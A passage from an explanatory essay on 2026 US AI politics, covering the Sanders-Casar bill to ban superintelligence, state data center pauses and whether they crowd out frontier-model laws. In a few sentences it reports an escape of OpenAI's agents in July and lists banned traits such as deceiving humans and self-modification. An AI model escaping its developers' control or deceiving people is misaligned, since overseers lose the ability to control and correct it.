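One of Purser's readers thought the bill could be worthwhile even if it never passed, because people worried about jobs or the environment might listen to a warning about AI from someone who took their concerns seriously. The reader hoped the next version would contain more measures aimed at AI itself.

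### From data centers to superintelligence

Six months later, on September 23, Sanders did return with such a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he unveiled with Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the overthrow of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

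Unlike the moratorium, this bill targets dangerous capabilities, so it largely avoids the complaint that data center bans miss the dangerous models. It would ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans, to modify itself or to help design biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill covers too much. One of the traits is the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors themselves had said current models can do, so the bill would apparently outlaw the leading companies' existing products.

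There is some reason to think that the moratorium bill prepared the way for the new one. Both would halt something until Washington has rules for AI, and both would require federal approval before release. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a "renewed" demand for a pause and connects the new bill's unusual politics to the earlier fight over data centers, in which Sanders and Bannon were on the same side. The sponsors' announcement contains nothing about the earlier demands on electricity bills, union labor or subsidies, but the fear of extinction survived. Leicht had predicted that a broad coalition would drop that fear first.

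That probably reflects Sanders's own views more than anything the moratorium achieved. He justified the bill in September by saying that AI companies were losing control of their systems, and his main example was the escape of OpenAI's agents in July (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). He was already talking about extinction before he proposed the moratorium, and would quite possibly have written a bill like this after the escape anyway.

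The new bill's list of supporters also suggests that the moratorium didn't lead its coalition to worry about superintelligence. If it had, unions and environmental groups should have been prominent on the list. The supporters the Associated Press described, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), were instead experts and employees of AI companies, who didn't need a fight over data centers to make them afraid of AI. One was a safety researcher at OpenAI, and another was a Google DeepMind engineer who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

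Some people who wanted limits on AI still had objections to the bill, despite its more precise target. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, was open to a temporary pause but opposed a permanent ban by one country in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). The Associated Press described the bill as unlikely to pass.

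In November, after the Democrats had won Congress, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI. He thought it might attract some Republicans. Narrowing a bill to win votes is nearly the opposite of the moratorium's strategy of adding something for each partner.

### Looking tough on AI

Masley worries that voters may accept a ban on data centers in place of rules for frontier AI. He imagines two candidates, one who wants strict rules to prevent an AI catastrophe and one who wants to ban data centers. He suspects that voters would now consider the second candidate tougher on AI companies, even if the ban didn't affect the most dangerous models. Politicians could then get credit for acting on AI by supporting a moratorium, and another AI law, this time for frontier models, may seem unnecessary. Masley admits that he doesn't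 know whether this will happen, and that the public might get both a moratorium and frontier rules.

Local moratoria can't directly displace frontier laws, because counties don't normally write rules for AI models. Displacement is a greater risk in state legislatures and Congress, where the same lawmakers could pass either a moratorium or a frontier law. These four states are among the clearest cases.

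| State | Action on data centers | Law on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| California | No statewide pause | Signed September 2025 |
| New York | Governor paused some state permits, July 2026 | Signed December 2025 |
| Maine | Legislature passed a pause, governor vetoed it, April 2026 | No comparable law |
| Texas | Governor paused permits, August to November 2026 | No comparable law |

New York shows that a state can adopt both a frontier law and a pause. But Hochul signed the law seven months before she ordered the pause. Masley worries about what happens when the pause comes first, so New York offers little evidence about that concern.

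Maine and Texas fit his prediction better, since both acted on data centers and not on frontier models. But there are simpler explanations. Maine has hardly any AI industry to regulate, and the Texas legislature normally meets only in odd-numbered years, so it had no regular session in 2026 to pass a frontier law. California has most of the leading AI companies and many of their critics, which probably explains its frontier law better than its lack of a data center pause does.

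Four states, picked because they are well known, can't establish whether moratoria make frontier laws less likely. If Maine passed a frontier law next spring, half of the table's evidence for crowding out would disappear.

Individual politicians don't follow one pattern either. Sanders proposed a moratorium and then a ban on superintelligence, so the moratorium didn't satisfy him. But he is unusually committed to the subject, and Masley is more concerned about politicians who want an easy win. Newsom regulated models but left data centers mostly alone. In October 2025, soon after signing the frontier law, he vetoed a bill that would have made data centers report their water use. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governor's race with a list of conditions for data centers that had nothing to do with what AI models can do. She comes closest to the kind of politician Masley describes, but there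 is no sign that she would have run on frontier AI if data centers hadn't been available as an issue.

Congress provides slightly better evidence for his worry. By July, the House had moved forward with the Ratepayer Protection Act, which addresses data centers' effect on electricity bills, but in September the Associated Press wrote that Congress had done little to rein in the AI industry. Legislators were making progress on electricity bills but not on catastrophic risk. However, a law about electricity bills helps more voters and threatens AI companies less than one about catastrophic risk, so it would probably have moved faster even if the two issues had never competed for attention.

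The behavior of possible presidential candidates that month suggests otherwise. Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced his own plan to regulate AI. Data center moratoria had been in the news all summer, so voters evidently hadn't decided that restricting data centers was enough. However, the escape of OpenAI's agents and Coxon's resignation had just frightened many people, and those events may have overcome a crowding-out effect that would return in a quieter year.

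Casar's skinny bill could provide a much better test if it reaches a vote in the new Congress. Researchers could compare members who had already backed limits on data centers with colleagues from the same party and similar districts who hadn't. If the first group were less willing to restrict frontier AI, that would be the first real evidence for Masley's fear. If they were more willing, it would support the organizers who think that people who join one fight are more likely to join the next.
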